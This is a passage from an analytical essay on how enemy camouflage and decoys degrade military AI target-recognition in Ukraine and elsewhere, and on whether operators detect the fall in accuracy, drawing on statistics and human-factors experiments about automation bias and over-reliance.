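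Russia's war against Ukraine offers the best public examples. In 2023 Russia began laying tyres on the wings of parked bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on it. Russia also painted outlines of aircraft on its airfields. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024), the airpower analyst Justin Bronk says the likely aim was to draw drones with simple image recognition away from real planes.

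By 2025 Ukraine had drones with recognition software, but according to the Institute for the Study of War, people still had to modify and retrain the models for new surroundings. In June 2026, while Ukrainian drones were attacking supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front, pictures appeared of Russian trucks painted with zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint might work better than many people realise. A person can easily recognise a striped truck, Humphreys said, but a classifier would need training on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern. RFE/RL had already found a picture of a truck with black and white swirls.

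None of these reports gives hit rates from before and after the paint appeared. Humphreys repeated the argument in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), but he based it on how such models work, not on measured strikes. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) was more cautious, saying the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, whether the drone also has a thermal camera, and whether the paint hides heat. The stripes also don't prove that the Russians know they work, because paint is cheap enough to try on a guess.

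Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can tell decoys from real equipment by their shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), though the ministry has an incentive to present its software as effective. CSIS also found that AI helps against decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. But Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told a reporter for Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets, because they are all camouflaged, and that it suits large offensives in which the targets are in the open. This is one company's estimate, but a manufacturer has little reason to understate what such technology can do.

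How long a fall in accuracy lasts depends on how quickly each side can respond. Moore described a case in which developers need six months to teach a model about tyres, and the next day the enemy puts something else on the wings. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies try to shorten the cycle with small models that they can retrain quickly on small sets of pictures from their own operations or social media. According to DroneXL (2026), they can also use the defence ministry's battlefield data, which stay under the ministry's control. Even so, developers cannot collect pictures of a new pattern until the enemy uses it, so the pattern will usually work for some time.

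Guan and colleagues describe how retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns from new data gets worse at what it could do before. A drone model retrained on striped trucks could start to miss plain green ones, and if the developers test it only on stripes, they will not notice.

Overall, the evidence supports premise 1. The measured falls in accuracy are large, but they come from new places, weather and camera angles. The evidence for falls that an enemy has caused on purpose consists of expert opinion, one manufacturer's estimate and the enemy's own behaviour. It is reasonable to believe they happen, but nobody has published their size.

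### When people notice

Operators have noticed some of the worst failures. Manson told Hendrix that when the Maven team took its first algorithms to Somalia, the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. It also marked far too many things. The analysts disliked it and soon stopped using it. Even after it began to be useful, according to Kraus, more than half of its detections were wrong. In Ukraine, too, the Americans realised that the algorithms were failing and asked for better ones.

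In these cases the failure was severe, and people could compare the labels with the picture. A drone pilot could recognise a striped truck on a screen just as easily. Premise 2 is therefore weak when accuracy falls sharply and an operator is looking at the image. It is stronger when accuracy falls moderately, when the object would fool a person too, or when the operator sees only a symbol on a map.

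Time pressure also makes mistakes harder to notice. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's account that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from around 1,000 a day to 5,000, while the ability to verify or cross-check them declined with little notice. An analyst with four seconds to look at an image may miss a decoy they could have spotted in a minute.

### Missing ground truth

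If a mistake isn't visible in the image, someone has to find out what the object really was. After a strike, the remains may be behind enemy lines, hidden by cloud or in pieces too small to identify. In Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off. This made the system less accurate and also left it unable to assess strike damage, which would have been one way to check its accuracy.

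Checking for errors also takes people. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team that assesses civilian casualties from ten people to one shortly before the war with Iran. The team did not evaluate algorithms, but its findings could have revealed some wrong labels.

Even when the military confirms a mistake, it may be unable to trace the error to a model. In February 2024 a US air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that this was a mistake. Moore had said that algorithms helped to identify targets for that night's strikes. When The Independent and Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, asked about the case, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this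 strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars had reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to select targets.

It remains unknown whether AI contributed to al-Rawi's death. But if the military cannot say which strikes relied on a model, it cannot use their results to work out how often the model is wrong.

### Missed threats and rejected labels

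Units have more reason to check the objects they strike than the ones they leave alone. If an analyst rejects a correct "launcher" label, the unit doesn't strike the launcher or assess any damage, and it records the label as a false alarm that the analyst caught. If the classifier misses a launcher, the analyst has no label to review. The unit may find out about the launcher when it fires, but it would have to go back through old images to learn whether the software had missed it.

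The paint example shows how hard it is to detect a loss of sensitivity from the labels alone. When sensitivity falls from 90 to 45 per cent, the number of "hostile" labels per 1,000 objects drops from 220 to 130, and 69 per cent of them are right. If the enemy had instead withdrawn some of its forces and used no paint, leaving 94 hostile objects per 1,000, the classifier, still at 90 per cent sensitivity, would also produce about 130 "hostile" labels, and 65 per cent of them would be right. Even an officer who checked every "hostile" label would have trouble telling whether the enemy had withdrawn its forces or hidden them.

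A rise in labels can also have different causes. The decoys raise the count from 220 to 340, but so would reinforcements that brought the number of hostile objects to about 341 in every 1,000. The share of labels that are right would be 90 per cent with reinforcements and 53 per cent with decoys. The operator has to check some of the objects to tell which has happened.

### Confidence that stays high

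In the Air Force program, the software's confidence scores did not drop to warn users of its lower accuracy. The way many classifiers calculate confidence helps explain why.

A typical classifier gives each possible label a raw score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. To get the percentage for one label, it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of that label's score, and divides the result by the total for all the labels. Suppose a clear picture of a launcher scores 4 for "launcher", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "bus". The confidence in "launcher" is then

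e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3, or about 94 per cent.

Suppose an unfamiliar object resembles none of the three and scores −3, −6 and −7. The confidence in "launcher" is again 94 per cent, because only the differences between the scores affect it. The percentage measures how much better "launcher" fits than the other labels, so the operator cannot tell from it whether "launcher" fits well.

A model's confidence falls for some unfamiliar pictures, and engineers can build separate checks to flag inputs unlike the training data. Such checks might well catch a zebra-striped truck. A good rubber decoy is harder to catch because it closely resembles the launchers in the training data. The picture then justifies a high score for "launcher", even though the label is wrong.

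A model's scores can also become misleading while it still ranks cases well. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of models that predicted acute kidney injury. The models remained about as good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but their stated probabilities were no longer calibrated. A military equivalent would be a classifier that still put the most suspicious vehicles at the top of the list, but gave them a 90 per cent probability of being hostile when only 60 per cent were. Staff would see a list in a sensible order and might have no reason to doubt the probabilities.

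### How many cases it takes to detect a fall

Even with reliable ground truth, a unit needs enough cases to tell a real fall in accuracy from bad luck. Suppose the accuracy of a system's labels has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent. If the unit checks ten labels, it should expect two errors instead of one, but a system that is still 90 per cent accurate will make two or more errors in ten about a quarter of the time.

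Statisticians handle this by fixing two risks in advance. Suppose the unit accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Because it is looking only for a decline, it uses a one-sided test. The standard approximation for the number of checked cases is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

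The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 to the 80 per cent chance of detection. If the unit can establish the truth about three objects a week, it needs 23 weeks to collect 69 cases. All of them must date from after the fall in accuracy, because older cases would make the system look more accurate than it now is. In June 2026 the Russian paint patterns seem to have changed within days or weeks.

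Large falls in accuracy are much easier to detect. The accuracy of the invented launcher crew's software fell from 95 to 60 per cent. If the crew checked seven labels and raised the alarm when two or more were wrong, it would detect the fall 84 per cent of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 4 per cent. At three checks a week, checking seven labels would take just over two weeks.

A small fall in accuracy can take years to confirm. In the earlier example, a drop from 92 to 88 per cent reversed the decision to strike. With the same two risks, detecting that drop takes about 324 cases, or 108 weeks at three cases a week.

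A force that strikes many targets could collect cases faster. At the 340 targets a day of the Iran campaign, checking one in every hundred would yield 69 cases in about 20 days, more than half of the 38-day campaign. The unit would have to pick the cases at random, because the targets that are easiest to verify may also be the easiest to classify. If the enemy had introduced decoys for launchers only, and launchers made up a tenth of the targets, collecting 69 launcher cases at that rate would take about 200 days.

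## Over-reliance, and how people react when a system gets worse

A unit that needs months of checks to confirm a fall in accuracy must still decide how to use the system's labels in the meantime. Premise 3 is that operators who do not know of the fall will keep relying on the system as before. Taken literally, this is almost certainly true, because people who see no sign of a change have no reason to act differently. But operators often get some signs, such as an odd-looking picture or a burning "launcher" whose rockets never explode, and it is harder to say how much evidence they need before they change what they do.

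### Reasons for accepting a wrong label

An analyst may accept a "launcher" label on an inflatable decoy for several reasons. One is automation bias, where the analyst looks at the picture but relies on the label and so never looks for the missing tyre tracks. Another is complacency, or monitoring the system too little. After weeks of accurate labels, the analyst opens only a few of the pictures. In both cases the analyst could have caught the mistake by checking more carefully, and might well have done so after hearing about the decoys.

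Time pressure can also force people to accept a system's output. The hurried analyst who gets a new label every four seconds may have to accept the labels even if their trust is perfectly calibrated. Whoever set that pace has in effect already decided to rely on the software, so news that its accuracy has fallen would be more useful to that person than to the analyst.

Even an analyst who doubts a system's output and has time to check it may no longer have the skill to do so. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues warned in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* that cockpit automation may weaken pilots' ability to return to manual control. They based this warning on earlier aviation research and did not quantify the loss.

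Loss of skill also changes whether following the system counts as over-reliance. In the earlier camouflage example, the operator alone was right 80 per cent of the time and the system's accuracy fell to 65 per cent. If years of accepting the system's labels have reduced the operator's own accuracy to 60 per cent, following the system is the better choice and no longer counts as over-reliance. But the unit is then right only 65 per cent of the time, less than the 80 per cent the operator once achieved alone.

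A unit may not notice this loss while the system works well. Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 100 engineering students who designed trusses, or load-bearing frameworks, with suggestions from an AI. When the AI was right 80 per cent of the time, the students' own ability was barely related to their final scores (a correlation of 0.11, which could easily be chance). When it was right only 20 per cent of the time, more able students tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33).

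Over-reliance can lead an operator to commit errors of commission, which are actions based on a wrong output, such as firing at a decoy. It can also lead to errors of omission, where the operator fails to act because the system gave no alert, for example by driving into an ambush that the software missed. New decoys mainly cause errors of commission, and new camouflage mainly causes errors of omission.

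Checking for omissions takes more work because there is no label to inspect. In the earlier example of the painted trucks, the classifier labelled 130 of 1,000 objects "hostile", and 40 of those labels were wrong, so an analyst reviewing the 130 would find a mistake in about every third one. The other 870 objects included 110 hostile ones that the classifier had missed. The analyst would have to examine about eight unlabelled objects to find one of these, compared with 39 before the enemy used the paint.

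### Why good performance leads to less checking

In the best-known experiment on complacency, published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main test, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched for malfunctions. The software missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. By the usual account of the results, participants caught about 33 per cent of the software's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82 per cent when it varied.

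The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Some people in the steady condition had software that was consistently poor, so attention could lapse even when the software's record was not excellent. People with the changeable software had learned that it could get worse, but a military classifier that works steadily for months is like the steady software until the enemy changes its methods.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether the software's reliability was constant or varied. Complacency therefore seems to occur only when people have other tasks to do at the same time. In 1997 the same three researchers replicated the main result with twelve non-pilots and found that moving the automated task to the centre of the screen did not prevent complacency.

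Missing a failure is also weak evidence of carelessness. Someone with three tasks has to divide their attention, and it makes sense to give less of it to a task where a closer look rarely finds anything. The crew gains less from checking the software as it becomes more reliable. If checking a label takes two minutes and 95 per cent of the labels are right, the crew finds one error for every 40 minutes of checking. If 99 per cent are right, finding one takes three hours and 20 minutes.

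If accuracy then falls to 60 per cent, the crew would find an error every five minutes by checking. But if it has stopped checking, it cannot see that checking has become worthwhile again. Not checking was sensible before the drop but is now over-reliance, even though the crew has become no lazier or more trusting.

People may make less effort even with a system they undervalue. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement, but still made less effort when the AI was confident. If a classifier's confidence stayed high when its accuracy fell, operators would make less effort on many of the wrong labels.

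### A chess assistant that got worse

The quality of the software in the 1993 experiment either stayed constant or kept switching. *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied a single lasting change in quality. In the study, 100 people each solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, a player chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final move. For half of the players, the AI suggested the best move 80 per cent of the time in the first 20 puzzles and only 20 per cent of the time in the last ten. Its other suggestions were bad moves. The other half of the players had the poor AI first and then the good one.

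In *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence during an artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the instructions explained the task and promised a prize for a score above 40. After each final move, players saw a message saying whether it was advantageous. The AI's quality changed "without notice", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, but players saw the results of the fall immediately. Most artillery crews cannot expect such quick feedback.

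*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed the data. Among players whose AI got worse, 69.6 per cent of final moves were good in the ten puzzles before the change. This fell to 20.8 per cent in the next five puzzles and rose to 32.8 per cent in the last five. The quality of the moves players chose before seeing the AI's suggestion did not fall similarly, so harder puzzles do not explain the drop.

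A player who copied every suggestion would have made about 80 per cent good moves before the change and 20 per cent after it. The actual figures are close enough to suggest that many players did copy the AI. But Liu does not report how often players found a good move on their own, and the puzzles were hard, each with a checkmate four moves away. If players alone were right 30 per cent of the time, they had fully recovered by the end, and most of the fall came from losing a good assistant. If the figure was 60 per cent, bad advice was still making their play much worse.

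The same problem affects another of Liu's results. Only four of the 48 players in that calculation (8.3 per cent) got back to 90 per cent of their earlier performance. That performance included help from a good AI, so a player who wisely ignored the bad one could still have fallen short. The experiment also ended ten puzzles after the change, while the players were still improving.

The original analysis is better evidence of over-reliance. Chong and colleagues found that players' confidence in themselves, rather than in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. Players often blamed themselves for bad moves, even when the AI was at fault, and then relied on the AI more.

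The feedback probably made this easier, because it showed players only whether the final move was good, not how the AI's suggestion compared with the move they had first chosen. A crew that hits a decoy gets similarly ambiguous feedback, and may blame a blurred camera or its own haste instead of the classifier. The finding also complicates premise 5, because an operator who comes to think less of a system may still follow it if they think even less of their own judgement.

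### Flawed answers and harmful updates

Users of a chatbot have to notice problems in individual answers. Ding and colleagues tested their trust-monitoring prototype with 15 people, some of them experts. A researcher secretly planted flaws in some of the chatbot's answers, targeting qualities the participants had said were important to them. Each time, the prototype lowered its on-screen estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness, but in 16 of 25 cases its estimate of the participant's trust did not change. Among non-experts working on the financial tasks, estimated trust rose slightly on average.

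Some participants may not have noticed the flaw, while others may have noticed it but not minded. Several accepted incomplete answers to open-ended questions but were strict about calculations and sources. The prototype may also have missed real changes in attitude, because its trust estimate depended mostly on whether people accepted an answer. It did record a clear reaction when a non-expert working on the legal tasks spotted a planted flaw, and the trust estimate fell from 0.876 to 0.650. Ding and colleagues say the results describe how their prototype behaves, not how users behave in general.

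A system can also get worse through an update meant to improve it. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a program that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a game board. After each round of corrections, most of them watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the program worse.

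Some participants watched both versions of the program on the board where they had just made their corrections. When the update had made the program worse across a set of 18 boards, they chose the better version only 42.0 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Other participants, who saw a board on which the two versions' scores differed the most, chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so asking whether the demonstration was helpful would not have revealed the problem.

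In a group that received updates automatically, about 65 per cent of them improved the program, so it was reasonable to expect an update to help. But a demonstration on the corrected board mostly showed people whether the program had learned that one correction. A drone unit could misjudge a retrained classifier in the same way if its developers demonstrated it only on zebra-striped trucks.

The participants had made the corrections themselves, so they may have been more inclined to see an improvement. Operators who receive an update from a contractor have less personal stake in it. They may also have no chance to compare the old and new versions.

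### What helps people adapt

In some experiments, people respond well to a poor system. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), people played an online game in which they clicked on a map to drill for oil. An aid of high, medium or low accuracy suggested where to drill, and players learned the yield of each spot immediately after clicking. Players practically ignored the low-accuracy aid after the first click, and followed the better aids more closely. With the low-accuracy aid, they scored 70 points per click, while the aid would have scored 33 on its own.

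These players had little trouble adjusting their reliance, but their stated opinions changed less. In a survey after the game, median acceptance of the aid differed by less than five points out of 40 between accuracy levels. Solans and colleagues conclude that people may be only partly aware of how inaccurate an aid is. A questionnaire could therefore miss a change in reliance that is obvious from behaviour.

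The oil game did not test a sudden fall in accuracy during play. Its players also had a good alternative to following the aid, since people without any aid outscored even the best one. Both the oil players and the chess players got immediate feedback. Neighbouring spots on the map had similar yields, so oil players soon had their own idea of where to drill and could compare the suggestions with it. The chess players, however, learned only whether a move was good or bad, in puzzles that many of them probably could not solve. Feedback may therefore help most when operators know enough to judge the advice separately from their own choice.

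Feedback can make people more confident in their decisions instead of warier, even when they use a worse aid. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, average confidence rose with feedback from 3.2 to 4.0 for people using the better aid and from 3.0 to 3.3 for those using the worse one. Feedback appeared to help people tell the aids apart, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

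Making a judgement before seeing the advice can also encourage scepticism. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found this among people who decided whether two faces matched and then saw AI advice that contradicted them. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted it, but when they correctly switched to the AI's answer, they were no more confident than when they made a mistake. Such scepticism helps after a system gets worse but does harm while the system still works well. Liu found the same trade-off among 244 people judging art. Those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

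The size of the fall matters too. Suppose the launcher crew expects 95 per cent of labels to be right, but allows a 1 per cent chance that new decoys have cut this to 60 per cent. Each wrong label it discovers is eight times as likely if the decoys are there (0.40/0.05), so it multiplies the odds of decoys by eight. Each correct label multiplies them by about 0.63 (0.60/0.95). If the crew checks ten labels and finds four errors, the odds become

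(1/99) × 8⁴ × 0.63⁶ ≈ 2.6,

which is a probability of about 72 per cent. Ten checks are enough to turn a faint suspicion into a strong one.

For a fall in accuracy from 92 to 88 per cent, each error the crew finds multiplies the odds of such a fall by only 1.5 (0.12/0.08). If the crew checks ten labels and finds one error, which is about what it should expect, its estimate of the chance that accuracy has fallen stays at 1 per cent. The crew would not be at fault for carrying on as before, even if the small fall has made it wrong to strike.

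A long good record can make people slower to react when a system gets worse, if they give all their experience equal weight. Suppose a crew checks 100 labels and finds 95 right, then the software's true accuracy falls to 60 per cent and only 12 of the next 20 are right. The crew's overall average is still 89 per cent. If it had checked 1,000 labels before the fall and found 95 per cent right, the average would be 94 per cent. Real crews may give recent errors more weight than this. The chess data cannot show whether a longer period of good performance slows people's reactions, because every player had 20 puzzles before the change.

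Some evidence suggests that bad experiences affect trust more than good ones. Carnegie Mellon University reports that in the truss experiment, designers' confidence in the AI changed when it performed poorly but not when it performed well. Solans and colleagues also cite research in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost confidence in it more quickly than they would have in a human adviser. People who react this way would be unlikely to over-rely on a system after its accuracy fell, but they might abandon one that was still useful.

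Premise 3 is therefore most convincing when operators are busy and rarely learn whether the system was right, and much weaker when they can judge its advice themselves and see the results quickly. Most of the people who adapted in these experiments had found out that the advice was poor, so their behavior is better evidence against premise 2, that the fall in accuracy stays hidden, than against premise 3.

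### From experiments to combat

Crews in combat usually get much worse feedback than the chess players, who saw a message after every move and still did not adapt at once. A crew that waits days for a damage assessment will probably take longer. Combat workload is also closer to the condition in which complacency appeared than to the one in which monitoring was the only task. In these respects the experiments may understate the danger.

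Many military operators, however, have the advantages of training and experience, much more at stake than a small prize, and rules that require a second source. Professional experience seems to help, but it does not fully protect people from bad advice. Liu also reanalysed data from 223 participants in a dermatology study, who had an average of 15.5 years' experience in the field. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell from 51.0 per cent before they saw its advice to 43.9 per cent afterwards. For the people judging art, it fell from 51.2 to 34.0 per cent.

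The tasks were different, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise. When the dermatology participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer only about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the people judging art. People who seldom follow a system lose less when it gets worse, but they also gained less from it before. In a trip-planning task with 258 people, wrong advice barely changed the share of correct answers, which went from 47.3 to 45.7 per cent.

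Crews may also learn to recognise errors caused by enemy deception more easily than people could recognise the errors in the chess experiment, where the researchers mixed good and bad suggestions. Solans and colleagues note that people can judge a system's accuracy more easily when its errors are consistent and a simple rule separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. For example, a crew that discovers that the decoys never leave tyre tracks can reject the system's labels on objects without tracks and keep using the others, at least until the enemy starts making tracks too.

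Most of these experiments tested people working alone, whereas a military mistake can pass from one person to another. Liu points out that a shared model may give many members of a team the same misleading advice, and that an organisation may remove independent checks after a period of strong performance. Removing those checks could cause over-reliance even when each operator is alert. If a commander sends the second drone elsewhere because the classifier has performed so well, the crew cannot use that drone to check the labels when the decoys arrive.

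## What experiments with military personnel show

Premise 3 concerns soldiers, but most participants in the experiments described so far were chess players, students or online volunteers. One line of research on soldiers began with a survey of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aeroplanes were friendly or hostile. Participants practised on five aeroplanes and learned each time whether they were right. They then judged ten more, with parts of each aeroplane hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer.

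In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its advice was right.

The people who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that this fades as they learn more.

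The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because a change of answer counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong. The low rate at the top also comes from only the 25 participants who got both questions about AI fully right. And participants identified just 53 per cent of the practice aeroplanes correctly, barely better than guessing, so many of them were choosing between their own guess and a stranger's opinion.

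### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time, and the civilians 11.6 per cent. Cadets switched more often for a well-tested adviser (8.5 per cent) than for one still in testing (4.6 per cent), while civilians switched about equally often for both (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Neither group responded very differently to AI and human advisers.

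Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' attention to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It suggests that cadets listen to information about a system, which gives premise 5 some support. But the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets were responding to its reputation. A classifier that passed all its tests before the enemy introduced new decoys would have the same good reputation, so cadets might follow it too.

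The paper's summary tables give higher switching rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians. These cover all the rounds in which participants received advice, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain how the lower figures relate to them. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, would not account for the gap, since it would only reduce the rates to about 12 and 20 per cent. The lower figures are roughly half the higher ones, so they may leave out some kinds of switch, but that is a guess. The difference between the groups is similar on both sets of figures, with the cadets' rate at 56 per cent of the civilians' on the lower figures and 61 per cent on the higher ones.

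Premise 3 depends more on how often people followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues examined this in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aeroplane to check what the AI told them. Civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0 per cent), and cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9 per cent). Those totals include rounds in which the AI was right. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that civilians switched to it 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent.

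Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice, in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. These figures are probably far too high. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers counted 229 of those as aversion. Yet cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aeroplanes correctly, so in most of these rounds the AI's answer probably matched their own. The count seems to include cadets who were right at first, got the same answer from the AI and kept theirs, so it cannot show how often cadets rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake.

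### Why the cadets did better

The cadets' skill could explain part of their advantage. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aeroplanes correctly, against 52 per cent for the civilians. People who can do the task have good reason to keep their answers, while people who are guessing lose little by switching. But skill also gave the cadets more opportunities to switch to a wrong answer, because when there are only two options, wrong advice contradicts only people who were right at first.

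The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. A person with a 77 per cent chance of being right in each round will score three or fewer out of five about a third of the time. The adjustment may therefore have removed only part of the effect of skill.

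The difference in timing is harder to deal with. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of being a cadet from the effect of the three years between. In those years many people tried chatbots and saw them make mistakes, which could have made civilians more sceptical too. Kahn and colleagues answer that identifying aeroplanes does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person probably still knows little about AI. They accept that wider exposure to AI tools accounts for some of the cadets' stronger background. A new survey of civilians would show whether the timing affected the comparison.

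It is also unclear whether the cadets' training helped. The researchers did not train anyone or compare cadets before and after a course, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents the result as a success for training. Once the analysis controlled for which group people belonged to, those with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

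### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Cadets identifying aeroplanes have a quite different task from officers approving strikes. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The project's research question, according to its University of Haifa outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, was whether people would defer to intelligence from AI because it seems objective and efficient.

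One experiment's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (mainly harm to civilians). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. This gap disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

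Officers who prefer human sources can still rely too much on the AI. Suppose that 60 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and that officers approve 80 when a person supplies the intelligence and 70 when the AI does. At least ten of the AI-supported strikes they approve are then unjustified. To tell whether participants relied on the AI too much or too little, researchers would need to know which strikes were justified and how often each source was right.

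The gap between reliance on human reports and reliance on the AI can also widen at high collateral damage without any fall in trust in the AI. Suppose an officer expects human reports to be right 95 per cent of the time and the AI's 88 per cent. If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for striking is 80 per cent, and the officer acts on either report. If more civilians are at risk and a wrongful strike is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, and the officer acts only on the human report, even though their trust in the AI is the same.

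Approval can also depend on factors other than the source. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. News that a classifier had become less accurate might have little effect on someone who wanted to strike anyway.

More detail could help or harm officers when the AI's accuracy falls. It helps if it makes them more willing to use good AI intelligence. But a good decoy can also come with convincing details, such as a clear picture, a warm engine and a plausible location. Extra information protects officers only if some of it reveals the mistake, for example a record showing that two people carried the "launcher" into place.

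### Australian cadets and labelled video

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which officer cadets in Australia played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remote-controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person appeared and produced either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone. The cadet had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels of the kind that vision software produces, some had wrong labels, and some had none.

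The first 54 cadets watched clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. The researchers thought the footage might have been too clear for the cadets to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 more cadets. The labels again had no significant effect.

| | Correct labels | No labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, clear footage | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
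| Right decisions, blurred footage | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these percentages to one of their two series of clips, but they match the overall rates for both series combined. With blurred footage, cadets did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, almost certainly by chance. The 27 cadets made only about 108 decisions with each kind of label, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 12 percentage points. Even so, cadets reported that wrong labels had a negative effect on 45.2 per cent of the relevant decisions in the blurred round.

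In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak response. The researchers had told the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels from the start. People also tend to prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar machine. That preference would not help an air defender who sees only a symbol on a screen.

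Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels once they had spotted a mistake. Operators who react this way would soon abandon an excellent system, because a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time has a better than even chance of making at least one mistake in its first 14 labels. The same operators would be hard to fool after new decoys arrived, provided they could recognise a mistake.

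### The case that under-reliance is the larger danger

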